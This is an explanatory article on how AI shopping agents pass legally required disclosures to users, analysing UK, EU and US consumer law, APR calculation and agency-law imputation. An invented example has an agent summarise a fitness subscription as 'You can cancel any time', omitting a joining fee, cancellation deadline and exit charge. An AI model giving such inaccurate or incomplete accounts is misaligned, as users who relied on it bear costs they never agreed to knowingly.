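# How AI agents pass legally required disclosures on to the people they act for

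## Why disclosures exist and what changes when an agent reads them

A mandated disclosure is information that a law requires a seller to give a buyer, often in a set form and at a set time. Examples include the annual interest rate on a loan offer and the notice that a free trial will turn into a paid subscription. Legislators require disclosures because the seller knows more than the buyer. The seller wrote the contract and enters into it thousands of times, while the buyer may see it only once. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) describes the typical buyer as a novice who faces an unfamiliar and complex choice and must deal with an experienced party that has its own interests. The disclosure is supposed to help the buyer choose well and keep the seller from abusing its position.

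Lawmakers often require disclosures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred disclosure duties. Their list of businesses that owe disclosures includes mortgage lenders and dog breeders. Part of the appeal is that a disclosure duty bans nothing, so a buyer can still take a bad deal as long as the seller has described it.

All of this assumes that a person reads the disclosures. An AI agent, here meaning a system that reads, compares or buys for a person, can read them instead. OpenAI released an early agent, Operator, as a preview in January 2025. When an agent does the reading, the person who will pay learns only what the agent passes on about the terms.

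### From the seller's page to the user

The seller, the business that offers the goods, service or credit, owes the disclosure and publishes it somewhere: on a checkout screen, in a linked contract, in a confirmation email. The agent opens some of those pages and processes their text. It then writes a message to the user, the person for whom it acts, or it completes the purchase and reports afterwards. A further company, the agent provider, supplies the agent. (Lawyers call the user the principal, and they use the word "agent" for a human representative too; "agent in law" marks that older sense.)

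The relay is the step in which the agent tells the user what a disclosure says before the contract binds the user. It can fail if the agent never opens the linked document or misreads a clause. It can also fail when the agent reads everything correctly but leaves a clause out because the user asked for a short answer.

The information that reaches the user can then be defective in two ways. An omission is an item that applies to the user and is either required by law or material (likely to affect the user's decision), but that the agent does not convey by the decision point. The decision point is the last moment at which information can still change what the user agrees to. For example, an accurate account of an exit fee comes too late if the user can no longer avoid the fee. A distortion is a statement by the agent that the seller's terms do not support.

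### An invented example

The following subscription is invented, and so is the agent's message about it. A fitness company offers these terms:

- The first 7 days are free.
- The subscription then costs $30 a month for at least 12 months.
- The company charges a $50 joining fee when the trial ends.
- A user who leaves early pays half of the remaining payments.
- A user who does not want the paid subscription must cancel 24 hours before the trial ends.

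Twelve payments of $30 plus the $50 joining fee bring the first paid year to $410. A user who leaves after three payments owes half of the remaining $270, which is $135. With the joining fee and the $90 already paid, three months of membership cost $275.

The user asks an agent about the offer, and the agent replies, "Free for 7 days, then $30 a month. You can cancel any time."

| What the user does | Cost the user would expect from the agent's message | Cost under the terms |
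|---|---|---|
| Stays for the first paid year | $360 | $410 |
| Leaves after three payments | $90 | $275 |
| Tries to cancel on day 7, then leaves after one payment | $0 | $245 |

The last row is the joining fee, one payment of $30, and half of the eleven payments that remain, $165.

The agent's first sentence is accurate, but the message omits the joining fee and the cancellation deadline. The second sentence is a distortion because it promises without qualification that the user can cancel at any time, when the contract has a 12-month minimum and an exit charge. The free trial lets the user decide by the end of the sixth day instead of at sign-up, but that helps only a user who knows about the deadline. The user can't tell from the message that anything is missing, whereas a person on the company's own page would at least have seen a link to the terms.

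### How much people read without an agent

That person might not have followed the link. The best evidence comes from *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014), which tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. One or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the end-user licence agreement, the contract that governs use of the software, and most of those shoppers read only a small portion of it.

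Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen had data on the exact sequence of pages each user visited and the time spent on each, according to a draft they circulated in 2009 under the same title, with a smaller set of companies. They separated shoppers from people who had come for a manual or a troubleshooting forum. They counted any visit to the licence that lasted at least one second as "access", which is a generous standard.

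The study tested an economic argument known as the informed-minority hypothesis. According to this argument, if enough buyers read the terms and the seller cannot tell them from those who don't, the seller will offer everyone decent terms to avoid losing the readers. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, who applied the idea to contract terms in 1979, gave a numerical example in which one third of buyers had to be informed. The study's figure of 0.2% is far below that. Bakos and colleagues also estimated what it would cost a software company to offer one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support. The company would do better to lose every buyer who reads the licence than to offer that term, and this would probably still be true with ten to a hundred times as many readers. They do not conclude that software terms are bad, since concern for their reputation may lead sellers to offer decent terms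 even when few buyers read them.

If agents read the terms for a third of all buyers, the informed minority might for the first time reach the size in Schwartz and Wilde's example. But reading alone would not be enough, because the seller is under pressure to improve its terms only if bad ones lose it sales. An agent that reads the fitness contract and reports "you can cancel any time" does not add to that pressure.

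The licence study applies only partly here because it measured attention to a long contract behind a link. Many mandated disclosures appear next to the "buy" button, where people take in some of the information without trying. They lose this incidental exposure when an agent completes the checkout for them. An agent that passes on a few of the linked terms may well leave the user better informed than before, but it leaves the user worse off if it omits a fee that was shown beside the price.

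Survey results agree with the browsing data, though they are less stark. Kang and McCosker (2026), in *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of American adults said they frequently click "agree" without reading privacy policies, and another 22% said they sometimes do. Respondents probably overstate how often they read the policies.

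People who have an AI service read documents for them also accept the service's own documents, including its privacy policy. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of AI providers' privacy policies. They found these were about 53.6% longer than a baseline of traditional software policies and written at college level. OpenAI's averaged 2,797 words and xAI's 5,646. An xAI policy of that length would take 24 to 44 minutes to read at 128 to 238 words a minute, the range from an earlier study that Kang and McCosker describe.

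Finding a service's terms may be a bigger obstacle than their length. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat. The terms were spread across 21 documents, and only Mistral, the company behind Le Chat, kept its terms in one. The link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page. A list that was supposed to contain Gemini's specific terms led back to the page where the researchers had started. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble locating Google's terms.

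Pandit and colleagues had two people independently annotate each service's terms using a list of 59 questions. In 57 cases only one annotator reported a piece of information, because the other missed it or one of them misjudged its relevance. In another 29 cases the two gave conflicting answers. The annotators were researchers with a codebook and examples, and they still needed an adjudicator. There were 24 disagreements for Copilot, 23 for DeepSeek and two for Le Chat. Different pairs handled different services, so some of that variation may come from the annotators. Still, it fits the guess that terms are easier to annotate correctly when they are in one place. That matters for an agent too, because it has to find the documents before it can summarise them.

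The terms of all six services disclaim any assurance of accuracy, so a user who relies on one of them to read a seller's contract has no contractual assurance that the reading is accurate.

### The case against disclosure, and the reply

If so few people read disclosures, the laws that require them may be a mistake. Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed" in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a short statement of the case he and Schneider make in their book of the same name. In their 2010 article, Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that the failure is inherent. A disclosure succeeds only if lawmakers pick the right information, sellers present it properly, and buyers notice it, understand it and use it. Each of these steps is unlikely, and it is even less likely that all of them will happen.

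They put most weight on the buyer. People do not want to make many of these decisions. In one study they cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 for wanting information about their treatment but only 33 for wanting to make the decision themselves. Disclosures also accumulate, so even someone willing to master one cannot master them all.

An agent weakens part of this argument because it does not tire and can read a contract of 5,000 words almost as easily as one of 500. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also complain that disclosure most helps the people who need help least, since educated people make better use of it. An agent could narrow that gap if people who read poorly get agents that read well. Reluctance to decide is harder to remove. A user who delegates to avoid thinking about a purchase will want a short answer, which can easily leave out a joining fee. The agent then takes on the legislature's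 problem of too much information, though it has to decide what to show one user rather than every buyer.

Some critics of the duty to read would solve that selection problem by law. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes that sellers be able to enforce unexpected, unfavourable terms only if they had put them in a standard "warning box", with the most important first. An agent could then use the box to decide which terms to report and in what order.

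The main reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that disclosure does more than instruct readers. In *TMI?*, a review of their book, Bubb (2015) accepts much of their criticism and expects that an honest cost-benefit analysis would lead to the repeal of many mandates. But he rejects a general presumption against disclosure, because some mandates change what sellers do or what people buy. When Los Angeles made restaurants post hygiene grades, food-borne illness fell by 20%. Grades in San Diego and New York brought no health benefit. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, and in New York a restaurant's score in one year was a poor predictor of its later scores. Bubb takes this as a reason to ask what Los Angeles did right.

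His evidence from salad dressing bears more directly on sellers who prefer not to disclose. Before a 1990 act made nutrition labels compulsory in the United States, producers typically labelled their low-fat dressings but not their high-fat ones. Once every bottle carried a label, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly. Buyers had apparently not assumed the worst when a label was missing, and there is little reason to think they would when an agent's message leaves out a fee.

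Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubted that a few careful readers could serve as "reading agents" for everyone else. They argued that someone who reads through contracts is not a typical customer, and that sellers can try to identify such people and treat them better than the rest. The first objection is weaker when an AI agent reads for the buyer, but the second still applies because a seller that can recognise an AI agent can show it something different.

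Disclosure also supports enforcement, because people other than the buyer can check published terms. Working only from published documents, Pandit and colleagues concluded that the terms of the six AI services contain potentially unfair clauses under EU consumer law, with enough substance for authorities to investigate. Their analysis didn't require ordinary customers to read the terms, so the same kind of check would be possible if every customer used an agent.

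The record can also protect the seller. Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that American courts may strike down an oppressive term partly because the seller hid it, and that a formally correct disclosure can defeat that argument even if nobody read it. Fine print can also affect buyers who ignored it. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) found across four studies of contracts formed through fraud that fine print people had neglected at signing had a significant detrimental effect on them afterwards. The fitness company in the example hid nothing, since its written terms state the joining fee, the minimum period, the exit charge and the deadline. A user who complains that "you can cancel any time" was false will find that the sentence came from the agent.

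## What disclosure laws require a seller to show

A seller can publish every relevant fact and still break a disclosure law. The fitness company's terms include the joining fee, but if customers could find it only by opening a link after they had typed in a card number, the company would probably be breaking American law. A disclosure duty can have up to five parts:

- Content: the facts the seller must give, such as the total price.
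- Wording or format: set phrases, a standard form, or a rule that certain facts appear together.
- Prominence: how easily a buyer will notice the facts.
- Timing: the point in the purchase by which the seller must give them.
- Acknowledgement: something the buyer does to show that they know they are taking on a duty to pay.

Legislators wrote most of these duties with a web page or a sheet of paper in mind. An agent may instead receive the offer through a data feed, a structured file in which the seller's system lists the price, the currency and other details as named fields. A feed can carry content if someone has created a field for it, but it has no type size or buttons.

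### The total price

Section 230 of the UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* applies to an "invitation to purchase", which is a commercial message that gives a product's characteristics and price and lets the consumer decide whether to buy. The seller must include the total price, with every fee, tax and charge that the consumer must pay. If the seller cannot calculate part of the price in advance, it must explain the calculation as prominently as it would have shown the total. A fitness company that advertised only the monthly price to British customers, and mentioned a compulsory joining fee at the end of checkout, would probably break this rule.

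Under section 225 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, leaving material information, such as a compulsory fee, out of an invitation to purchase is unfair in itself. A regulator therefore does not have to show that the omission was likely to change anyone's decision. A misleading statement is unfair only if it is likely to make the average consumer take a different decision. These provisions took effect on 6 April 2025, according to *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Hill Dickinson. Mondaq's *Time to Start Preparing for the New UK Subscription Contracts Regime* reports that the Competition and Markets Authority, one of the bodies that enforce them, has since fined the AA driving school £4.2 million for drip pricing, the practice of revealing compulsory charges late in a purchase.

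EU law also gives buyers a remedy they can use without a regulator. Under Article 6 of the Consumer Rights Directive (2011), a consumer does not have to pay an additional charge that the seller failed to disclose before the contract was made.

The nearest American rule is much narrower. The *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees*, issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took effect on 12 May 2025. It covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging, so it doesn't apply to a fitness subscription. Any business that offers, displays or advertises such tickets or lodging must comply, including third-party platforms. A company whose agent shows users hotel prices might therefore have to make the required disclosures itself, though this seems untested.

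The American and British rules also define "total price" differently. The FTC lets a business leave government charges and shipping out of the advertised total, as long as it discloses them before the consumer agrees to pay. For a $200 hotel room with a compulsory $40 resort fee and $30 in tax, an American hotel may advertise $240, while the British rule would require $270. Either number can pass unchanged through a data feed in a field named "total price", but an agent that compares the two without knowing which law defined each will get the comparison wrong.

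### How an annual percentage rate combines interest and fees

The Truth in Lending Act (1968) and Regulation Z, the detailed rules under it, require American lenders to state the cost of a loan in two figures. The finance charge is the cost in dollars, including interest and most fees the lender charges as a condition of the loan. The annual percentage rate, or APR, expresses that cost as a yearly rate on the money the borrower can actually use.

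Suppose someone borrows $1,000 for a year at 10% interest, and the lender deducts a $30 fee at the start, so the borrower receives $970. If the borrower repays $1,100 in one payment at the end of the year, the finance charge is $130 and the APR is 130 ÷ 970, or 13.4%.

Most consumer loans have monthly payments, which makes the calculation harder. At 10% interest, twelve equal payments on $1,000 come to $87.92 each and about $1,055 in all, so the finance charge falls to $85. To find the APR, the lender looks for the monthly rate *i* at which those payments are worth exactly $970 on the first day:

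970 = 87.92/(1 + *i*) + 87.92/(1 + *i*)² + … + 87.92/(1 + *i*)¹²

The monthly rate is about 1.317%. Multiplying it by twelve, as Regulation Z requires, gives an APR of 15.8%. The borrower pays fewer dollars than on the single-payment loan, but the APR is higher because repayment starts after a month, so the $30 fee covers a smaller average balance, about half the amount borrowed.

An APR loses less than almost any other disclosure when it is sent through a data feed, because it is a number with a legal definition and an agent that also has the payment schedule can check it. But lenders in the EU compound the monthly rate instead of multiplying it by 12, so the same loan would show about 17.0% there. The American finance charge also leaves out some costs, including late fees and an application fee that the lender charges to every applicant, successful or not. An agent that presents the APR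 as the full cost of the loan could therefore omit a fee even if the lender calculated the APR correctly.

### Set wording and separate lists

Regulation Z also controls how disclosures are worded and arranged. For an ordinary fixed-term loan, the lender must use the terms "finance charge" and "annual percentage rate" and briefly explain each. It must group the required disclosures together and keep them separate from unrelated material. For most mortgages, the lender must use a standard form.

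Legally defined terms such as "APR" let borrowers compare offers, but an agent can easily make offers harder to compare by paraphrasing. In the loan above, an agent might call the APR "the interest rate", which mislabels a correct figure. It might also report only the 10% interest rate when the user asks what the loan costs, which hides the fee. A data feed can preserve the legal term as a field name, but this helps the user only if the agent keeps the term or explains it properly.

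European and British legislators have paid more attention to which facts appear near the moment of purchase. Article 6 of the Consumer Rights Directive lists about twenty items that a seller must provide before a distance contract (a category that includes any ordinary online sale). Article 8 requires the seller to display a few of these directly before the consumer places an online order that costs money: the main characteristics of the product, the total price, the duration of the contract or the conditions for ending it, and any minimum period of obligation.

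The UK's subscription rules use a similar split. Under section 256 of the 2024 Act, a seller must give the consumer "key pre-contract information" and either give or make available a longer list of "full pre-contract information". The key items must appear together and apart from everything else. In an online sale, they must be in writing, and the consumer must be able to read them without taking any steps beyond those needed to enter into the contract. A link to the key items would therefore not comply, which makes sense given how few shoppers open linked terms.

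Software can open a link easily, so the ban on extra steps matters much less for an agent. The split between key and full information is still useful because it reflects a legislature's judgement about what a buyer most needs to know. An agent that has to write a three-sentence summary could use it to decide what to include. A seller can mark the key items as a group in a data feed. If the seller instead sends forty fields in alphabetical order, the feed contains all the information but no longer shows which items are key.

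### Prominence

Many American laws require a seller to disclose terms "clearly and conspicuously". The FTC's fees rule contains one of the agency's fullest definitions of that phrase. Under that definition, a disclosure must be difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. On a screen it must stand out through features such as size, contrast and location, and online it must be unavoidable. Nothing else in the communication may contradict it.

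Other rules are more exact about how prominent a disclosure must be. Regulation Z requires the finance charge and APR on a fixed-term loan to be more conspicuous than almost all the other required disclosures. In the table that accompanies a credit card application, the APR for purchases must be in at least 16-point type. The British Act uses general standards rather than measurements. Under section 230, a seller "omits" information if it provides it unclearly, too late, or in a way the consumer is unlikely to see.

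A requirement for sixteen-point type can't be applied to a data feed, which has no type size. An agent that works from screenshots does receive the type size, but the rule is meant to catch the borrower's eye, and the borrower isn't looking at the screen. The seller could still convey the relative importance that the type size indicates, for example by marking the APR as the item to show first.

The FTC's general standard is easier to apply to an agent's message than the exact measurements are, because it describes the effect on an ordinary consumer and treats size and contrast as means to that effect. One could ask whether the user would notice the exit charge and understand it. One could also apply the ban on contradiction, which a message would fail if it gave the 12-month minimum correctly and then added "you can cancel any time". These are only possible uses of the standard, though,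 and the seller's legal duty still concerns the seller's own communication.

When British authorities decide whether a seller has left out material information, they must consider the limits of space and time in the medium, along with any steps the seller took to supply the information elsewhere. Those limits may explain an omission from a radio advertisement, but a seller that left the joining fee out of a data feed could hardly claim that it lacked space.

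### Timing

The *Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act* (2010), known as ROSCA, is the main US federal statute on online subscriptions. It applies to a "negative option", in which the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to pay. The fitness company's free trial is one, since a customer who does nothing becomes a paying member. The seller must provide text that clearly and conspicuously discloses all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information, get the customer's express informed consent before charging the account, and offer a simple way to stop recurring charges.

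Congress wrote ROSCA in response to shops that passed their customers' card numbers to other companies, which then enrolled the customers in membership clubs. Congress noted in its findings that people expected to be charged only if they handed over their card details. Typing in a card number was a sort of warning that they were making a purchase. ROSCA therefore bans the shop from passing on the number and requires the second company to get the full account number from the consumer.

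An agent with a stored card can load the terms and submit the card number a second later. The seller has then disclosed the terms before obtaining the billing information, and can prove the order of events from its logs, but the user has had no time to object. The EU rule that certain facts appear "directly before" the order has the same weakness, as does the British requirement to give information as close in time to the contract as is practicable. These rules put the facts in front of a person who is about to click, but an agent that receives them at that point has the least opportunity to consult the user.

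A waiting period works better because it gives an agent time to report the terms and the person time to reply. Under Regulation Z, the borrower on most mortgages must receive the Closing Disclosure, the form with the final costs, at least three business days before becoming bound by the loan.

The British subscription rules will also require disclosures after the sale. Under the 2024 Act, a seller whose subscription starts with a free or discounted period must send a reminder before the first payment that the customer could still avoid, leaving a reasonable time to decide and cancel. The fitness company's customers have to cancel by the end of the sixth day, so the company would need to send its reminder within the first few days. The reminder could tell the user what an agent left out, provided that it doesn't go to an inbox that only the agent reads.

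### Acknowledgement

Article 8 of the Consumer Rights Directive contains the best-known acknowledgement rule. When an online order costs money, the seller must make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay. If the consumer orders by pressing a button, the button must carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. If the seller breaks this rule, the order does not bind the consumer. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over a hotel reservation that a guest had made with a button marked "complete booking". It held that national courts must consider only the words on the button when deciding whether it complies.

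Section 257 of the British Act applies the same penalty to online subscriptions but does not prescribe a phrase. In the final step, the consumer must expressly acknowledge that the contract imposes an obligation to pay. ROSCA requires express informed consent for a negative option but does not specify its form. In a membership-club sale, it also requires the second company to have the consumer click a confirmation button, tick a box or do something similar.

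If an agent orders through a data connection, there may be no button or label. The seller can send a field stating that the order creates a duty to pay, and the agent can send back a confirmation. This passes on the information, but the consumer may not get the moment to realise that money is about to leave their account, which the rule is meant to provide. Whether the agent's confirmation can count as the consumer's own acknowledgement depends on the law of agency.

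Under American law, when a loan secured on a home comes with a right to cancel, even a borrower's own signed acknowledgement creates only a presumption that the lender delivered the disclosures, and the borrower can rebut it.

### Which subscription rules are in force

A list of required disclosures built for an agent from a 2024 summary of American law may include requirements that are no longer in force. In October 2024 the FTC extended its Negative Option Rule to subscriptions generally, a change the press called the "click-to-cancel" rule. A federal appeals court struck down the new version on 8 July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis. The FTC formally restored the older text in February 2026, as Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026) reports.

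The restored rule dates from 1973 and covers only "prenotification" plans, such as a book club that announces each month's selection and ships it unless the member declines. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that just 25 sellers were subject to it, according to the agency's March 2026 notice, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans*. The notice invited comments until 13 April on whether to modernise the rule. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) explains that the FTC may then propose amendments or do nothing. It does not appear to have proposed a new rule by early December 2026.

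ROSCA and the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices in section 5 of the FTC Act remain in force. Di Giacomo's *What's New With the Restore Online Shoppers Confidence Act?*, a lawyer's guide updated in October 2026, describes continuing enforcement, including a 2025 settlement over Amazon Prime. Several states also have their own subscription laws.

The British subscription rules have not started yet. The government first planned them for spring 2026, postponed them to spring 2027 at the earliest, and then brought them forward to January 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Consumer Law Revolution continues* (2026). The draft of *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* sets a start date of 1 January 2027, but Parliament had not yet approved it as of early December. The rules will apply only to contracts entered into from that date, according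 to draft official guidance quoted in Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*. They will exclude utilities, insurance, financial services and telecoms, among others.

### Six items for the fitness subscription

American law has no complete list of what the fitness company must disclose. ROSCA requires the company to disclose "all material terms" but does not define the phrase. The FTC's notice sets out the minimum the agency expects sellers to disclose under section 5: that the offer is a negative option, what it costs in total, whether the seller will pass billing details to someone else, and how to cancel.

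British law is more specific. Schedule 23 of the 2024 Act lists the key information for a subscription, including the date of the first charge, the amount and frequency of payments, any minimum period, the notice a customer must give and the steps for ending the contract. The list also includes the minimum total amount the customer will become liable for, which is open to interpretation. For the fitness subscription, it might be the $410 a customer pays for the first year or the smaller sum a customer pays by leaving early.

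The early-exit charge is missing from the key list, possibly because section 254 defines a "right to end" a subscription as a right that the customer can use without more than a nominal penalty. Half of the remaining payments is far more than nominal. A member who pays that charge to leave in month four is therefore not using a "right to end" as the Act defines it, and the company would have to present the 12 months as a minimum period. The charge could still count as material information under section 227, which covers whatever the average consumer needs to make an informed decision.

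In the United States, enforcement strongly supports requiring sellers to disclose the exit charge. In 2024 the government sued the software company Adobe under ROSCA. The Justice Department's *United States Files Complaint Against Adobe and Two Adobe Executives* alleges that Adobe imposed a hidden early termination fee on millions of subscribers. The case ended in March 2026 with a settlement, described in *Adobe Agrees to $150 Million Settlement and Injunction*, that requires Adobe to disclose any such fee, and how it calculates the fee, before enrolling a customer. Adobe must also remind customers before a free trial of more than seven days becomes a subscription with an exit fee. The settlement binds only Adobe, and even if it applied to the fitness company, that company's trial of exactly seven days would be too short to require the reminder.

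The table applies these rules to the invented subscription, assuming that the company sells it online in each place and that the British rules are in force. It leaves out the statutory cooling-off rights that British and EU customers may have, because the invented terms don't mention any. The agent's message in the example conveyed only the first two of the six items correctly.

| Item | What the terms provide | Support in US law | Support in UK or EU law |
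|---|---|---|---|
| Trial length | 7 days free | Material term under ROSCA, because it fixes when charges begin | UK Schedule 23: date of the first charge |
| Monthly price | $30 | ROSCA; total cost on the FTC's minimum list | UK Schedule 23: amount and frequency of payments; EU Articles 6 and 8: total price |
| Joining fee | $50 when the trial ends | ROSCA; total cost on the FTC's minimum list | UK section 230 and EU Articles 6 and 8: total price |
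| Minimum term | 12 months | Material term under ROSCA, because it fixes the least a member commits to | UK Schedule 23: minimum period; EU Articles 6 and 8: minimum duration of obligations |
| Early-exit charge | Half of the remaining payments | ROSCA, as the government applied it to Adobe | UK section 227, if the average consumer needs it; EU Articles 6 and 8: conditions for ending the contract |
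| Trial-cancellation deadline | 24 hours before the trial ends | ROSCA; how to cancel, on the FTC's minimum list | UK Schedule 23: notice and steps for ending the contract |

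## Whether telling the agent counts as telling the person

Suppose the fitness company complies with every disclosure duty and shows all six items at checkout before it takes payment. The user's agent reads them but sends the same message as before, telling the user they "can cancel any time". The user tells it to go ahead, and the agent signs them up with a stored card. After three payments the user cancels. The company has already taken the $50 joining fee and now wants the $135 exit charge.

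The user will almost certainly fail if they argue that the contract isn't theirs because software made it. They might also argue that the company never told them about the charges, or that the agent provider should pay for its agent's mistake, and the law on those two points is much less settled. If the law treats the user as knowing whatever the agent read, they may be left with only the claim against the provider.

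### Whether the contract binds the user

Forty-nine American states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, according to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that starts an action, or responds to electronic records, without a person reviewing each step. That covers both a shopping agent and the seller's automated checkout. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the resulting terms.

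Section 14 rules out the objection that no human took part, but ordinary contract law still decides what the terms are and whether the user has some other defence. *Anumati* (2026), a paper on consent in the protocols that agents use, therefore slightly overstates the section's effect in describing it as binding the person even without their awareness. In their commentary, the drafters also assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions. They expected that artificial intelligence might change this, and left courts free to read the definition accordingly.

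The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more limited. It prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person. Other law determines whether it is. Attribution should be easy to establish in the fitness example, since the user chose the agent, gave it a card and told it to proceed.

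Section 10 of UETA also sometimes lets an individual undo a transaction after making an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. For instance, a person who orders 100 items instead of 10 may be able to undo the order if the site offered no chance to correct the number. The rule doesn't cover errors made by the user's own agent, so in that case the user has to rely on the general law of mistake.

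A retailer can try to remove any remaining doubt by stating in its terms that an order an agent places through a customer's account counts as the customer's order. Such a clause helps show that the agent had authority, but it does little to show that the customer knew what the order would cost. If only the agent read the clause, the retailer is also assuming that telling the agent counts as telling the customer, which is the point in dispute.

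### Imputation and the duty to inform

If the user had sent a human assistant to sign up, American law would also have a settled answer about the exit charge. Under a rule called imputation, whatever an agent in the legal sense knows counts as known by the person represented. The standard statement of the rule is section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the common law. The rule applies to the person's dealings with others and covers any fact that the agent knows or has reason to know, if it is material to the agent's duties. The main exception is for an agent who acts against the person's interests. An exit charge is plainly material to the job of buying a membership, so the company could treat the user as having known about it even if the assistant never mentioned it.

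Treating a person as knowing what their agent was told, which the law calls imputation, is less harsh than it sounds. Without it, people could avoid inconvenient facts by hiring someone else to hear them. The company making the disclosure also has no way of knowing what the agent and the person tell each other.

In return, section 8.11 requires an agent in law to make a reasonable effort to tell the client facts that the agent knows or should know, if the agent has reason to know that the client would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. The client can relax this duty, for example by asking to hear only about charges above $200. Without such an instruction, an assistant who forgot to mention the exit charge would probably have broken the duty. The client would still have to pay the company, but could sue the assistant for the loss.

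Software cannot take the assistant's place in this arrangement. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which uses agency law to analyse AI systems, reports that there appears to be a consensus that they are not agents at common law, and quotes commentary from 2006 that says this directly of computer programs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a language model cannot be an agent because it has no legal personality and cannot consent to act for anyone. It cannot owe duties either, so if the user is to have the protection that section 8.11 gives a human client, the law must place the duty on someone else, such as the organisation that deploys the system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act does not define "agent", so EU legislation does not fill the gap.

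A court could still apply imputation by analogy. *Governing AI Agents* mentions one way to justify this, which is to treat agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for using agency law gets stronger as a system becomes more autonomous. But a court that borrowed only section 5.03 would leave the user worse off than the client of a human agent who forgot to mention the exit charge. The court would treat the user as knowing about the charge, even though nobody had a duty to tell them.

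The alternative is to treat the agent as a tool, in which case it has no knowledge to impute to the user. The closest comparison is then a mailbox, since a letter can count as delivered even if nobody has opened it. The comparison is imperfect because a user who finds an unopened envelope at least knows there is something to read, whereas an agent may replace the disclosure with a summary.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading software had made cryptocurrency contracts at roughly 250 times the market rate. One side argued that the other had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. It looked at what the programmer knew, up to the time of the contracts. This test worked because the software was deterministic and the programmer had chosen the prices it would quote. It would not help much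 with the fitness subscription, because the engineers who built the agent have never heard of the company and the user who chose the company hasn't seen its terms.

### What the American statutes leave open

UETA contains no rule of imputation, but section 15 comes close to one. An electronic record counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses or has designated for records of that kind, in a form the system can process, even if no individual is aware of it. The fitness company could argue that the user designated the agent to receive its terms, and that the terms were received when they reached the agent.

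That argument has weaknesses. Section 15 also requires that the recipient be able to retrieve the record. An agent may open the terms in a temporary browser session on its provider's servers and discard the page a minute later, leaving the user nothing to retrieve. Similarly, when another law requires information in writing, Section 8 requires that the recipient be able to keep the electronic version. Section 8 also preserves other laws on how a seller must display or format information, so a seller can't rely on UETA to avoid a rule about prominence.

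Under E-SIGN, if a law requires a written disclosure to a consumer, as the Truth in Lending Act does for loans, a seller can generally provide it electronically only after the consumer agrees. The consumer must give or confirm that agreement in a way that reasonably demonstrates that they can open the kind of file the seller will use. An agent that clicks through this step demonstrates only that the agent can open the file. E-SIGN also defines "consumer" to include the person's legal representative, which software is not, but that definition deserves little weight here because Congress wrote it in 2000 with guardians and executors in mind. More importantly, E-SIGN leaves the content and timing of required disclosures to the laws that impose them.

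The answer therefore depends on those laws. The user's best argument may be that ROSCA requires "express informed consent", and a user who believed they could leave at any time was not well informed. The company will reply that it can only inform whoever is on its website, and that it informed the agent.

### The European Law Institute's 2023 position

The fullest attempt at an answer is *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), from the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that proposes improvements to European law. It examines how existing consumer directives would be affected if people widely used "digital assistants" to make contracts. It distinguishes the contract under which a provider supplies the assistant from the contract that the assistant makes with a seller.

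ELI attributes everything the assistant does to the consumer, including a decision to buy. If the assistant clicks a button marked "order with obligation to pay", that would presumably count as the consumer's own acknowledgement. ELI says that this does not make the assistant an agent in law, and that national rules on mistake still apply.

ELI regards attribution as justified only if the consumer keeps control of the assistant. It would therefore require three features in every assistant that a provider supplies to consumers:

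- The consumer can approve a contract, or object to it, before it becomes binding.
- The consumer can set and review the parameters that the assistant uses, such as a maximum price.
- The consumer can pause the assistant or switch it off.

ELI prefers a right to object for the first feature, because having to approve every purchase would defeat the purpose of automation. The consumer might get a phone notification that a contract is about to be concluded, with a short time to stop it, and would be bound if they didn't.

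The seller would still have the same duties to provide information. ELI relies on decisions of the EU's Court of Justice, which has held that consumer protection doesn't depend on what a particular person knows. In a 2015 case that ELI cites, the court accepted that a lawyer who took out a loan could still be a consumer. By the same reasoning, a capable assistant would not relieve a seller of its duties. ELI would also require sellers to provide the information both in a form that machines can read and in one that people can understand.

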